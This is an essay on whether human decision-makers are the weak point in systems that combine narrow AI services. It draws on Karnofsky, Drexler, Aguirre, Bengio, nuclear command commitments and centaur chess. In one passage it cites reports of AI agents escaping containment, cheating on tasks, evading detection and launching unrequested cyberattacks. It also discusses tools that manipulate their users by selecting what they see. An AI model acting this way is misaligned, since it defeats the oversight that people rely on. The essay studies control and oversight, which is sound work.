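# Human decision-makers as the bottleneck and weak point in systems that combine people with narrow AI

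## The proposal to combine narrow AI with human judgment, and the objection to it

Some AI systems do one kind of job, such as translating a text or predicting how a protein folds. Others can take on almost any task, and a growing number also act by themselves. A general agent pursues goals across many kinds of task, choosing and carrying out its own steps. Many safety researchers consider very capable general agents the most dangerous kind of AI, because people could lose the ability to correct or stop them.

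One proposal for avoiding that danger is to build many narrow AI services instead of a general agent, and have people combine the results and make the decisions. A narrow AI service delivers a bounded result for a defined task, using bounded time and resources. This definition follows the glossary of LessWrong, a web forum where much of this debate took place. Integration means combining the outputs of several services into one plan or decision, including choosing which outputs to trust and what to do next. The human integrator is the person or team that does this and makes the final decision. Critics reply that the human integrator is the weakest part of the arrangement, and that competition will push the integrator out of it.

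### Planning a defence against an epidemic

Suppose a new respiratory virus is spreading and a health ministry has three AI services. A forecasting service uses case counts and travel data to predict infections for each region and week. A drug-design service returns a ranked list of molecules that might block the virus, with an estimate of how toxic each one is. A logistics service uses data on stocks, factories and roads to produce a delivery schedule. Each service stops after delivering its result, and none can place an order.

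The ministry's team still has to set the questions and carry results from one service to the next. Setting the questions involves political choices, since a schedule that minimises deaths differs from one that treats all regions alike. The results also depend on one another. The forecast changes with the date on which a drug arrives. That date depends on which factory the ministry converts, and the choice of factory depends on the molecule. The first deliveries should go where the forecast shows the worst outbreak. The team therefore has to repeat the process several times before the results are consistent.

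The integrator also has to decide which of the AI's outputs to believe. The drug-design service may rank first a molecule unlike anything in its training data, which makes the toxicity estimate for that molecule unreliable. A good integrator notices this and chooses the fourth molecule on the list instead. This choice is an override, meaning a human decision that departs from the AI's recommendation.

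Keeping a service narrow takes work too. *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, advises against training a biology-only system directly on today's research papers. Papers mention the wider world and reveal a lot about the psychology of the people who wrote them. A weak AI would first have to translate them into bare facts of biology, which developers could then use to train a stronger system. That system would have little information to use if it tried to influence the ministry's team. It would also have no information about a public that refuses a vaccine, so the integrator has to supply it.

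### From Google Maps to Scientist AI

The best-known early statement of the idea is Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why GiveWell would not recommend donations to the institute, which was later renamed MIRI. One of his complaints was that the institute took for granted that advanced AI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can change the settings or ignore the suggestion. An AI like this, which computes and displays options but leaves every action to a person, is called a tool AI.

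Karnofsky described the difference between an agent and a tool as two short programs. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a data set. The agent's program then executes that action, while the tool's program displays it along with its likely effects and the other options that scored well. He thought programmers could almost always separate the calculation from the execution, and so build the tool instead. A tool might still misread a question and rank the wrong option first. But Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to deceive the user deliberately, because it would have no goal that deception could serve.

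A related idea is the oracle, which Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes as an AI that does nothing but answer questions. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* credits Bostrom, a philosopher, with the name. Narrow oracles with superhuman ability already exist, and *Superintelligence 15*, a reading guide to the book, gives the pocket calculator as an example. Karnofsky wanted to keep tools and oracles apart because people who wrote about oracles mostly pictured an agent with goals, locked in a box and able only to talk. Bostrom's category includes both the boxed agent and the tool without goals. The difference is large for an integrator because a boxed agent would have a motive to shape its answers.

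In a 2019 report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler moved from single tools to Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), a model in which a growing set of bounded services, rather than one agent, together perform any task.

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) builds on Drexler's model and adds the rule that nobody should, for now, build AI that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He locates the danger in that combination, and thinks AI with only one of these properties is fairly easy to manage, while AI with two takes serious effort. He also uses "tool AI" more loosely than Karnofsky did, and allows a tool some freedom to act if its makers can guarantee limits on what it does. The guarantee must give a probability of failure and a reason to believe that figure, as engineers do for aircraft. People must also stay at the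 centre of the work and make the important decisions. Within those limits, developers could combine many components into a system that is general and capable as a whole, although no single component comes near that level.

Aguirre wants to limit combinations of properties, while Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, wants to remove the goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others) and intelligence, and hold that a system needs all three to escape human control. A narrow service has limited intelligence, while their own design, Scientist AI, has no goals and very few affordances. Its world model generates theories that could explain the observed data and weights them by how well they fit and how simple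 they are. Its inference machine then averages over those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. The ministry would get a probability that a molecule is toxic, and that probability would reflect disagreement among plausible theories. If the theories disagreed badly, the system could propose the experiment most likely to resolve the disagreement, and human scientists would run it.

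Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a formal argument for the predictor at the core of this design. Their training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so the predictor learns to explain writers' motives without being pushed to copy them. The training also never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a release from LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio co-leads, compares the predictor to a scientist who reports the best explanation, rather than an agent that tries to change the world to get what it wants. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, such training is unlikely to produce a predictor that does serious harm when a safety filter is in place, because such harm would require coordinated errors across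 many answers and nothing in the training encourages them. The proof does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or people's misuse of an honest predictor, so the integrator has to deal with both.

### What the arrangement has to achieve

The proposal has become more attractive as agents have become common. Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), lists incidents from the preceding months in which agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to avoid detection and launched cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. A service that only returns a ranked list leaves much less room for such behavior.

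Aguirre adds that people would give up surprisingly little. Some of the most useful systems are already narrow. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into the language model GPT-4. He thinks medicine has plenty of researchers but that they need better tools. He grants that cures would come later under this approach and calls the delay a real drawback.

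People who think someone will build a dangerous general agent anyway demand more of a safe system. They want it to be able to do something about that agent. A pivotal task is one that would lastingly change the world's strategic situation, such as securing the world against dangerous AI. Defeating one epidemic would save a great many lives but would not be pivotal, because every AI laboratory would carry on as before. The LessWrong entry on pivotal acts describes a more extreme case, an oracle that outputs only machine-checkable proofs of theorems chosen in advance. The oracle would be extremely safe, but nobody has yet named a theorem whose proof would save anyone from dangerous AI.

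Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin* (2022) turns this into an argument against weak systems in general. His example of a pivotal task is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips on which AI runs. He does not advocate doing this, and says it slightly overstates the power a pivotal task requires. He argues that any system capable of it is too powerful to be safe through weakness, and that any system weak enough to be safe would not stop another laboratory from building a dangerous one some months later.

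The argument is strong against a plan in which one AI performs one enormous act, but weaker if many people and institutions bring about the change through separate acts. Andrew Critch suggests in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that this second route could work, and that it would require more coordination but carry less extreme risk. Aguirre's plan follows this route. Governments do the pivotal part through treaties and hard limits on computing power, and the tools only have to deliver the benefits. Much therefore depends on whether governments would uphold those treaties and limits. If they would not, the human integrators and their services have to match the general agents that other people are building.

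### Four claims against the human integrator

Critics often treat four separate complaints about the human integrator as one. Each can be true while the others are false, and a remedy for one may not address the rest.

The simplest complaint is that people are too slow. Computer engineers have a formula for this, Amdahl's law, which gives the overall gain from speeding up only part of a process:

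speedup = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Here h is the share of the original time that people take up, and s is the factor by which everything else gets faster. Suppose planning the epidemic response used to take 100 hours, of which 10 went on discussion, checking and decisions that stay with people. Then h is 0.1. If AI services do the other 90 hours of work 100 times faster, that work takes 0.9 hours and the planning takes 10.9 hours in total, which is about 9.2 times faster. Even with infinitely fast services, the planning would still take 10 hours, so it can never be more than 10 times faster.

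Once the services are in place, people account for 92% of the elapsed time. Making the services ten times faster again would save about 49 minutes, while halving the team's decision time would save five hours. Anyone who wants the plan sooner will therefore look next at reducing the time people take.

The formula holds only if the steps follow one another and the human part stays the same size. A team can beat it a little by reviewing one region's plan while the computers work on another. It can also do worse, because a service that returns 500 molecules where chemists used to propose five gives the team far more to read. How much a delay matters also depends on how quickly a decision is needed. Ten hours matters little in an epidemic that lasts for months. In high-frequency share trading, an example from Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a human overseer who accounts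 for half the delay would keep a firm from ever trading more than twice as fast, and the firm would lose to its rivals.

A team with unlimited time could still fail because it cannot judge outputs beyond its competence. Some answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as the factors of a number, which anyone can verify by multiplying them. There is no such easy check for a prediction of how a molecule will affect the liver over ten years. The problem gets worse as the number of outputs grows. Aguirre points out that a task of twenty steps succeeds only about half the time even if each step is 97% reliable. The same arithmetic applies to a plan that rests on twenty outputs, if their errors are independent, and the integrator has to find any faulty ones.

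People who work with automated tools tend to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, or to miss what the machine fails to flag, which is known as automation bias. Karnofsky expected it to help if a tool showed its reasoning, and Bengio and colleagues want users to be able to question each step of an explanation, as scientists do when they review one another's work. That would help with errors that an expert can recognise once someone points them out. Yudkowsky would reply that a pivotal task calls for AI because people could not work out the answer themselves, so they would most need help on the tasks where the answer is hardest to check. The main dispute is probably over how much easier it is to check an answer than to find one, which varies from field to field.

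The complaint about manipulation is that even an expert with ample time can go wrong if the services select what the expert sees. Gwern repeats a warning from the researcher Stuart Armstrong that a tool's summary may leave out the drawback people would care about most, or present a suggestion in its most attractive light. This can happen without the tool having a hidden goal. The company selling the service may have an interest in the answer, and Aguirre expects commercial AI assistants to become a main channel for personalised persuasion.

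Even an honest prediction can steer people. If the ministry publishes a forecast of a mild season, the public may take fewer precautions and the season may turn out severe. In other cases, any of several forecasts would come true once published, so the choice among them shapes events. Bengio and colleagues propose asking the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer. That removes the influence, but a ministry about to publish a forecast also needs to know what effect publication will have.

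The last claim is that competition pushes organizations toward handover, the transfer of integration from people to an AI system. This could hold even if human integrators were quick, competent and hard to fool. In the epidemic example, an AI that did the team's ten hours of work 100 times faster would cut the whole plan from 10.9 hours to one. A ministry might still keep the work with people, but an army or a drug company with three rivals would find that harder. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares observe that laboratories are building agents on purpose, because users and investors want them. Gwern argues in his essay that agents will also be more intelligent than systems that are not agents.

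Handing the human decisions to an AI recreates the autonomous, general agent that the proposal set out to avoid. An AI that reads the forecast, picks the molecule, converts the factory and then decides what to ask next is pursuing a goal across many kinds of task and choosing its own steps, even if each service it uses is narrow. In Aguirre's terms, the combined system was already general and capable, and the people in it kept it from being autonomous. Bengio and colleagues noted in 2025 that a user could likewise turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal and having a program carry out the answers. Their 2026 paper states that the system's guarantees do not rule out such use.

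In 2012, people raised an early version of this objection with Karnofsky, saying that rival teams would build agents to gain power quickly. He answered that anyone who did so would be ignoring ordinary caution out of greed, and that the remedy was security measures to stop them. His answer implies that the arrangement needs enforcement. Aguirre would enforce it partly through liability law. Anyone who builds or runs a system that combines all three properties would be liable for any harm it causes, even without fault, while makers of narrow or passive systems would remain under the ordinary rules. A company that removed the people from its composite system would therefore gain speed but also face the stricter liability.

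## Drexler's 2019 case that people can keep the strategic decisions

Competition gives an organization no reason to replace its people if they don't reduce the speed or quality of its work. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that people need not reduce either by much where it matters most. He says in his chapter on AI research that people can supervise the work from outside without slowing it. In the chapter on competition, he argues that leaders can let AI do most of the thinking about strategy and still make the choice themselves.

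### Participation, guidance and monitoring

A human role is hard to defend in AI research because the results speed up further research. A better training method helps to find the next one, so a delay in each round holds back every later round. Drexler addresses the worry that competing laboratories will therefore remove people from the cycle and give up safety for speed.

Drexler divides human involvement into participation, guidance and monitoring. Participation means carrying out a step inside the cycle, such as approving one experiment before the next can begin, and it is the only one of the three that delays the cycle. Guidance means setting the aims and assessing the results, for instance by testing how well a new component works in applications and moving resources toward the projects that did well. Monitoring means watching in order to step in if something looks unsafe. Drexler suggests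 watching the flow of information, the use of resources and the abilities of finished components.

Suppose an automated laboratory takes an hour to run each experiment, and staff working in shifts take another hour to approve each result before the next experiment can start. The laboratory completes 12 experiments a day. If a researcher instead reads a summary each morning while the machines keep running, it completes 24. In Amdahl's law, h includes only the human time that the machines have to wait for, so it stays at zero when people guide and monitor the machines without stopping them.

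But by the time the researcher reads the summary, a fault in the third experiment may have spoiled the 21 that built on it. And if a day's results take more than a day to read properly, the researcher must either make the laboratory wait, which means participating again, or leave some of the results unread. Drexler proposes that AI help by checking plans and actions and warning people of problems. He leaves open which kinds of misbehaviour these monitors should look for and how they should respond, and expects later experience and safety research to settle both.

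He also limits the argument to basic research, by which he means work on algorithms, training methods, components and research tools. Such work need not affect the outside world directly, but applications usually do. He sets applications aside, noting only that many will need repeated development with a lot of human involvement. This part of the argument therefore doesn't apply to the health ministry planning its epidemic response.

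A different chapter, on engineering design, comes closer to the ministry's position. Drexler argues there that human oversight is part of the work, because a design has to give people what they want and someone has to find out what they want. This is a good reason to consult people about aims and trade-offs, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that they can check whether a toxicity estimate is right.

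Even in basic research, monitoring protects people only if they understand what they are monitoring. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball quotes a July 2026 warning by leading technologists that they could be close to automating AI research, and that development might then move beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Drexler could reply that researchers can examine a component for as long as they like before anyone uses it. Extra time answers the objection that people are slow, but they may still be unable to judge what they are examining.

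### Fast decisions and slow ones

In his chapter on competition, Drexler concedes that competition will probably shift tactical decisions to AI. These include steering a vehicle, guiding a missile, launching a defensive missile and trading shares at high frequency. Computers already react faster than people in these tasks, and anyone who declines to use them may lose.

Strategic decisions have higher stakes and less urgency, and people may disagree about the criteria. Drexler thinks quality matters more than speed in these decisions. He mainly argues that an AI system able to make excellent decisions could also suggest excellent options. An organization can then benefit from the AI's judgment while leaving the authority with a person.

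The time people take to decide may not matter, as when a company is considering whether to build a factory. If AI cuts the preparation from three months to an hour and the directors then take a day to choose, the directors account for 96% of the elapsed time, and by Amdahl's law they limit any further speedup. But the factory will run for twenty years, and a rival whose AI chose immediately would be only one day ahead. A delay matters much only if it is large compared with how long the decision's effects last.

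The failure at Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares, is an example from the tactical end. On 1 August 2012, the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to a 2013 order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Knight had put new software on seven of the eight servers that routed its orders but missed the eighth, where the new instructions activated an old, disused function. That function kept sending orders to the market after it had filled the customers' requests. The system made over 4 million trades while processing 212 customer orders.

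The software was ordinary code, not AI, but no person could have approved those trades one by one and stayed in the business. So far the case supports Drexler's concession. It also shows that monitoring does little at that speed, because losses build up quickly while people work out what has gone wrong. Knight's computers had sent staff 97 automatic e-mails mentioning the error before the market opened, but these were not designed as alerts and staff did not generally read them. Once trading began, staff removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those servers too.

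The Commission faulted Knight for lacking automatic controls that would have blocked the orders before they reached the market. People can design such limits slowly, months ahead, and this is roughly the kind of control Drexler has in mind for fast systems. His example is US nuclear strategy. Planners have worked it out and revised it over decades, and because they chose the response in advance, the forces can launch a swift and overwhelming counterstrike.

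But a tactical failure can in effect decide a company's future. Within a week of its order router's failure, Knight needed a $400 million rescue from outside investors, and by the end of the year it had agreed to merge with a rival.

### Decisions that are both strategic and urgent

Nuclear strategy also contains the hardest case for Drexler's argument. Planners can decide in advance how a country should respond to an attack, but the government can judge whether warning signals show an attack only once they appear. That judgment is as strategic as any a government makes, and it may have only minutes to make it.

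AI could cause such moments. The Straits Times' September 2026 article *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports the views of two participants in a long-running US-China dialogue. If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network or launched a military cyber operation, Washington or Beijing might have minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution points out that the system could have malfunctioned, exceeded its instructions or fallen under someone else's control, and that the affected country might be unable to tell. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University warns that automated cyber exchanges could escalate too quickly for people to intervene. In both accounts, the fast systems that Drexler would let AI run cause an emergency that he would want people to handle.

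Other crises give people days to decide. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) describes the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, which quickly grew to include Indian airstrikes deep inside Pakistani territory. A few days is enough time to choose from a list of options, but probably not to question the assumptions behind it.

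Drexler expects events that call for a large, unplanned and superhumanly fast change of strategy to be rare, especially once leaders have had excellent advice for some time. He may be right, but a government can lose everything by misjudging one such event. He adds that a strategy approved by people could allow great flexibility in extraordinary circumstances. But if that flexibility belongs to an AI system, people have approved handing the decision over to it, because the system chooses how to respond to an event that the person who approved the strategy did not foresee.

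Drexler also suggests that a leader short of time could scan a menu of presumably excellent options and make "a quick, gut choice". This would keep a person in the decision and take perhaps a minute. But nobody can examine an option by instinct, so the leader would no longer do the checking that made a person useful. The quality of the decision would then depend almost entirely on the person or system that prepared the menu.

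A better defence is that governments create much of the urgency themselves. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation and to discuss automatic "firebreaks" in command systems that would disallow AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. Jiang proposes a military hotline for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported a step in that direction in September. Measures like these could give a leader hours rather than minutes to decide.

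Drexler's chapter says that leaders will keep control because each has good reason to, whatever their rivals do. But a country that gives up prompt retaliation, or waits on a hotline for an explanation, is depending on how its rival behaves. Keeping people in charge of the most urgent decisions therefore requires an agreement between rivals.

### Choosing from someone else's menu

Drexler wants AI advisers to compare options by Pareto criteria rather than a single score, because people's preferences are uncertain and costs, benefits and risks may not share a common measure. An option is Pareto-optimal if no other option improves on it in one respect without being worse in another. The adviser discards options that fail this test and leaves the remaining trade-offs to the person. Drexler adds that the adviser's proposals need not be designed to induce a particular choice.

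Even a perfectly neutral adviser can leave people with too many options to compare. If you give 1,000 plans random scores on two unrelated criteria, say cost and speed, an average of seven or eight will be Pareto-optimal, which is a manageable number. With five unrelated criteria, the average rises to about 157. No minister can compare 157 plans during an emergency, so the adviser has to cut the list further. The Pareto test provides no basis for doing so, and any rule the adviser uses will favour some values over others.

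Narrowing the options can matter more than choosing among them. If all five plans on the ministry's screen close the schools, the minister has no say in whether to close them. Kimball expects a similar problem in war, where commanders under pressure may receive algorithm-generated options that leave out creative, human-centred solutions. He thinks stress would also make leaders more prone to automation bias, and AI systems are well known for sounding confident when they are wrong.

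A leader who chooses from a menu can still be making the decision. Ministers and generals have always worked from options their staff prepared. They remain in charge because they can ask why an option is missing, change the criteria, or send the whole list back. Officials from different departments also tend to argue over the list before it reaches the leader. Drexler's model has a similar check. He wants AI systems to examine and criticise one another's plans, and a leader could ask a second AI service to look for what the first had left out. This would work as long as the services did not tend to miss the same things.

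All of these remedies take time. Drexler's claim holds up well when a leader has a week and can use a menu of options as the start of an inquiry, but a leader with two minutes has to take the options as they stand.

### The AI-advised chief executive

Business is a harder test of Drexler's case than slow government planning, because companies compete every day and can replace a leader who adds nothing. Richard Ngo raised this objection in *Comments on CAIS* (2019), after several conversations with Drexler. If chief executives cannot improve on one AI's strategic advice or another AI's execution of it, Ngo sees no reason to keep them. He expects the narrow systems to merge into one that decides and acts, possibly with an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats, but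 they differed over how likely it was.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, defended the human role in the discussion that followed. He accepted that AI would take over tactical decisions that need a quick response, but he weakly expected people to stay involved in nearly all important decisions, at least until achievements on the scale of curing cancer or ending global poverty. He compared this to how he uses Google Maps. He basically always follows its directions, but he checks that they do not lead onto a closed road.

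Shah also raised the counterargument that companies with AI chief executives might outcompete those run by humans. He thought the human-run companies' disadvantage would be small, because an AI adviser would do most of the cognitive work and the chief executive would only need to check that the advice made sense, perhaps with help from other AI services.

Ngo replied that this kind of involvement was irrelevant, and equivalent to the AI acting on its own while a human held a finger over the stop button. In his view, the AI would have the role of today's chief executives, and the humans that of today's boards of directors.

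The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* explains the US military's terms for this difference. A person is "in the loop" if a weapon needs an operator to select targets and authorise attacks on them. A person "on the loop" can stop an automated action, but the action does not require their input. Shah's chief executive is formally in the loop, because nothing happens without the executive's approval. But if that approval almost always comes, the role differs little in practice from holding Ngo's stop button, and the executive has moved from what Drexler calls participation to monitoring.

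Shah did not think this left people powerless, because society has significant control over chief executives today, at least compared with what people fear from a superintelligent agent. Ngo was less reassured because he sees chief executives as about the closest humans come to pure maximisers. They have clear measures of success and can act in almost any area, from opening factories to influencing politics. Nearly all their work is also mental, so advising a company well is about as hard as running it. An adviser that good already has the abilities of an agent. The computer scientist Wei Dai observed that someone could connect a strategic planner to a service that executes its plans.

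The comparison with Google Maps also overstates how well people can check an AI's strategic advice. A driver can easily see that a road is closed without relying on the map, but a chief executive whose AI recommends entering the Brazilian market has no similarly easy and independent way to check that recommendation.

Whether the executive's check is worth having depends on a few quantities. Let q be the share of the AI's advice that is bad, d the share of bad advice that the executive catches, and f the share of good advice that the executive wrongly rejects. Let L be the loss from following a piece of bad advice, and C the cost of rejecting a piece of good advice. The check pays for itself when

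q × d × L > (1 − q) × f × C

Suppose 2% of the advice is bad, and the executive catches half of it but also rejects a tenth of the good advice. Then following bad advice must do about ten times as much harm as rejecting good advice for the executive's review to be worthwhile. If the AI improves until only 0.2% of its advice is bad, the ratio rises to about 100.

This supports Ngo on routine decisions and Drexler on the few that could ruin the company, where L is enormous. As the advice gets better, the check is worthwhile for fewer and fewer routine decisions, and a company under pressure will drop it. Both results depend on the executive recognising a fair share of the bad advice. If d is close to zero, no stake is high enough to justify the check.

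### Human control of nuclear weapons

Drexler ends his chapter by predicting that senior decision makers will keep their authority unless somebody forces them out, perhaps because more powerful people have stopped trusting them. He argues that handing AI increasingly high-level decisions brings growing risks and shrinking benefits unless people have high confidence that it will consistently choose as they would want.

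Government statements on nuclear weapons have so far matched Drexler's prediction. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records that the two leaders, meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The newspaper Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary made the same point.

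Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the agreement the first such statement by the two countries and a basic principle from which to build, in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). He did not think anyone was about to give AI control of nuclear weapons. Asked whether the incoming Trump administration would carry out the agreement, he said he had no assurances.

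The Trump administration kept the principle after the change of president, reaffirming in May 2026 that a human would stay in the loop. Trump and Xi discussed the subject when they met in Shenzhen that November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the American account, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The main US and Chinese commitments differ a good deal in what they cover.

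| Date | Who made the commitment | What stays with people |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | United States, United Kingdom and France | Every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision on nuclear use |
| November 2024 | United States and China | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Fiscal year 2025 | US Congress | Human action in carrying out the president's decision |
| November 2025 | China | Ultimate responsibility, and control of all relevant weapons systems |
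| May 2026 | United States | Informing and carrying out the president's decision to start or end nuclear use |
| November 2026 | United States and China, in Bessent's account | Involvement in any military decision that AI makes, and no AI autonomy in major military actions |

The Lima wording covers only the decision, not the steps leading up to it. An AI system could assess the warning, draft the options and recommend one, and a president who then picked an option would satisfy the text. The American wording of 2022 and 2026 also covers informing the decision, but it is unclear whether an officer who reads out an AI's summary counts as the human in the loop.

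Governments have not settled such questions. As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions or guidelines, and no active discussions among the major nuclear powers on how to apply and enforce the principle. Russia objects to the phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements because it has no clear definition in international law. Jiang sees the same problem but wants the United States and China to define the phrase together, so that they cannot use identical language to justify different levels of autonomy.

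The Shenzhen understanding has not filled the gap. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a more general version from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the arrangement will work. Trump also promised at the summit to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI, according to WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026).

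Vagueness matters here because a government that cannot tell how much its rival has automated has a reason to automate more itself, in case it is falling behind. Bessent, however, said that the two countries' race for AI supremacy would not affect the agreement. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute wrote in February 2026 that both countries showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, even while they agreed on human control.

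Still, the agreement has outlasted New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic forces. Perry World House points out that New START expired in February 2026 without a successor and that the 2026 review conference on the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty ended without consensus, but it thinks AI in the nuclear domain may offer more room for cooperation than other AI or nuclear questions. By Drexler's reasoning, this may be because a rule that only people may order a nuclear strike protects a leader's own position, while a limit on warheads takes something away from the leader.

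Nuclear weapons are the easiest test of Drexler's prediction because a mistaken launch would be catastrophic, handing the decision to AI would gain very little, and the people who would have to give up the authority are presidents. A company choosing its next product, or an army choosing its next target, has less to lose from one error and more to gain from speed. The person who would lose authority also usually has a superior who can order the change.

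## Advanced chess: when the human partner stopped helping

Shah and Ngo could not settle whether a chief executive would improve on an AI's advice, partly because a company never learns how the decision it rejected would have turned out. Chess players get a result after every game, and they have competed with computer help since 1998. Human partners clearly helped at first, though people disagree about when they stopped helping.

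### Two amateurs with three computers

Garry Kasparov was world champion when he lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. The next year he tried playing with a computer's help. In the format he called advanced chess, each player may consult a chess program, known as an engine, on a PC during the game. Kasparov hoped the engine would prevent tactical blunders and leave the human free to think about strategy.

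In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) describes the first such match, which he played against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain. A month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess. With engines they drew 3–3, and Kasparov concluded that the machine had removed his advantage in calculating tactics. Ten games are too few to prove much, but the result is what one would expect if the engines had replaced a skill in which the two men differed.

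In June 2005, the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament that any combination of people and computers could enter. When four entrants were left, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) tentatively concluded that the strongest chess player in the world was a grandmaster with a computer. Four days later two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, used three ordinary computers to win the final 2.5–1.5 against a Russian grandmaster who had a strong colleague and computers of his own. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) notes that some grandmasters in the tournament had ratings 1,000 points higher than the two amateurs'.

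In *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth*, Stephen and Cramton (2005) explain how they chose their moves. They usually started with three candidates or fewer, taken from their own experience or from moves the engines agreed on. Each of them investigated different lines, and they compared the promising ones across engines. They had studied how each engine evaluated certain kinds of position. They also tried to look beyond the "horizon", the point at which an engine stops calculating and misses what comes next.

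In the third game of the final, almost every engine ranked the same pawn move first at move 23. The two amateurs moved their queen instead, because their opponent would then have to displace his own queen before advancing his central pawns. They won that game. Their method worked less well in very complicated positions, where they ran short of time, and they nearly lost a game in one such position in an earlier match.

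Kasparov concluded from the tournament that a weak human with a machine and a better process had beaten a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, a strong human with a machine and a worse process. Cramton and Stephen could not have matched the engines at chess, but they were useful as integrators because they were good at deciding which engine to trust and what to examine next.

One tournament is weak evidence for a general lesson, but *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) found something similar when it compared the same players in several kinds of tournament. Once engines entered the competition, ordinary chess skill no longer predicted who did well. Success depended instead on skill at selecting, tuning and working with engines, which was unrelated or even negatively related to chess skill. These results explain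 why some human-machine teams, often called centaurs, beat others, but they don't show whether a centaur beats an engine playing alone.

### Dating the change

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern dates the change to around 2007. From then on, Gwern says, wins came increasingly from human mistakes that the opposing engine could exploit, including clicking on the wrong square. People's contribution shrank largely to preparing the engine's openings.

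The results from 2007 are mixed. ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007) reports that a 32-processor machine playing alone finished first of 112 participants in that June's main event. But it came sixth in the final. According to Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (2007), the winners were Vasik Rajlich, the programmer of the engine Rybka, and his wife Iweta, an international master. Shoresh and Loewenstein's *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) states that centaurs consistently ranked first in the freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008, which fits the 2007 final but not the main event.

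The computer scientist Kenneth Regan looked at the quality of the moves instead. For *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013), he used Stockfish 4, a much later engine, to check 850 freestyle performances from those years and 849 by computers playing alone. Freestyle teams chose Stockfish's preferred move more often, and accounted for 85 of the 100 best performances on that measure. Their average error was slightly larger than the computers', but the computers' best games on this second measure had slower time controls, which gave the engines more time to calculate. Because Regan's comparison pools all four years, it can't show whether there was a sudden change in 2007, but it suggests that centaurs and engines were already close.

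Other sources put the change later. Business Insider's *Humans Are On The Verge Of Losing One Of Their Last Big Advantages Over Computers* reports the economist Tyler Cowen's view that as of 2008 a human with a computer was still generally better than a computer alone over a 90-minute game, although this was becoming less true. The blog post *centaurs of vibe coding* quotes an older account of a 2014 tournament that included engines playing without human help. A team of four people and several computers won, and the team's main decision maker had no official chess rating.

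Human players remained useful even longer in correspondence chess, where they may spend days on a move and the international federation (ICCF) allows engines. In 2017, Jon Edwards, who later became world correspondence champion, beat the reigning Russian champion with a new idea at move 12 (Edwards, 2023, *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*). An engine that searched only a few moves ahead would have concluded that the idea lost a piece. Edwards had prepared it before the game and used a computer to confirm that it worked. He thinks such wins became very rare once engines began using neural networks to evaluate positions, which he says happened about two years before he wrote.

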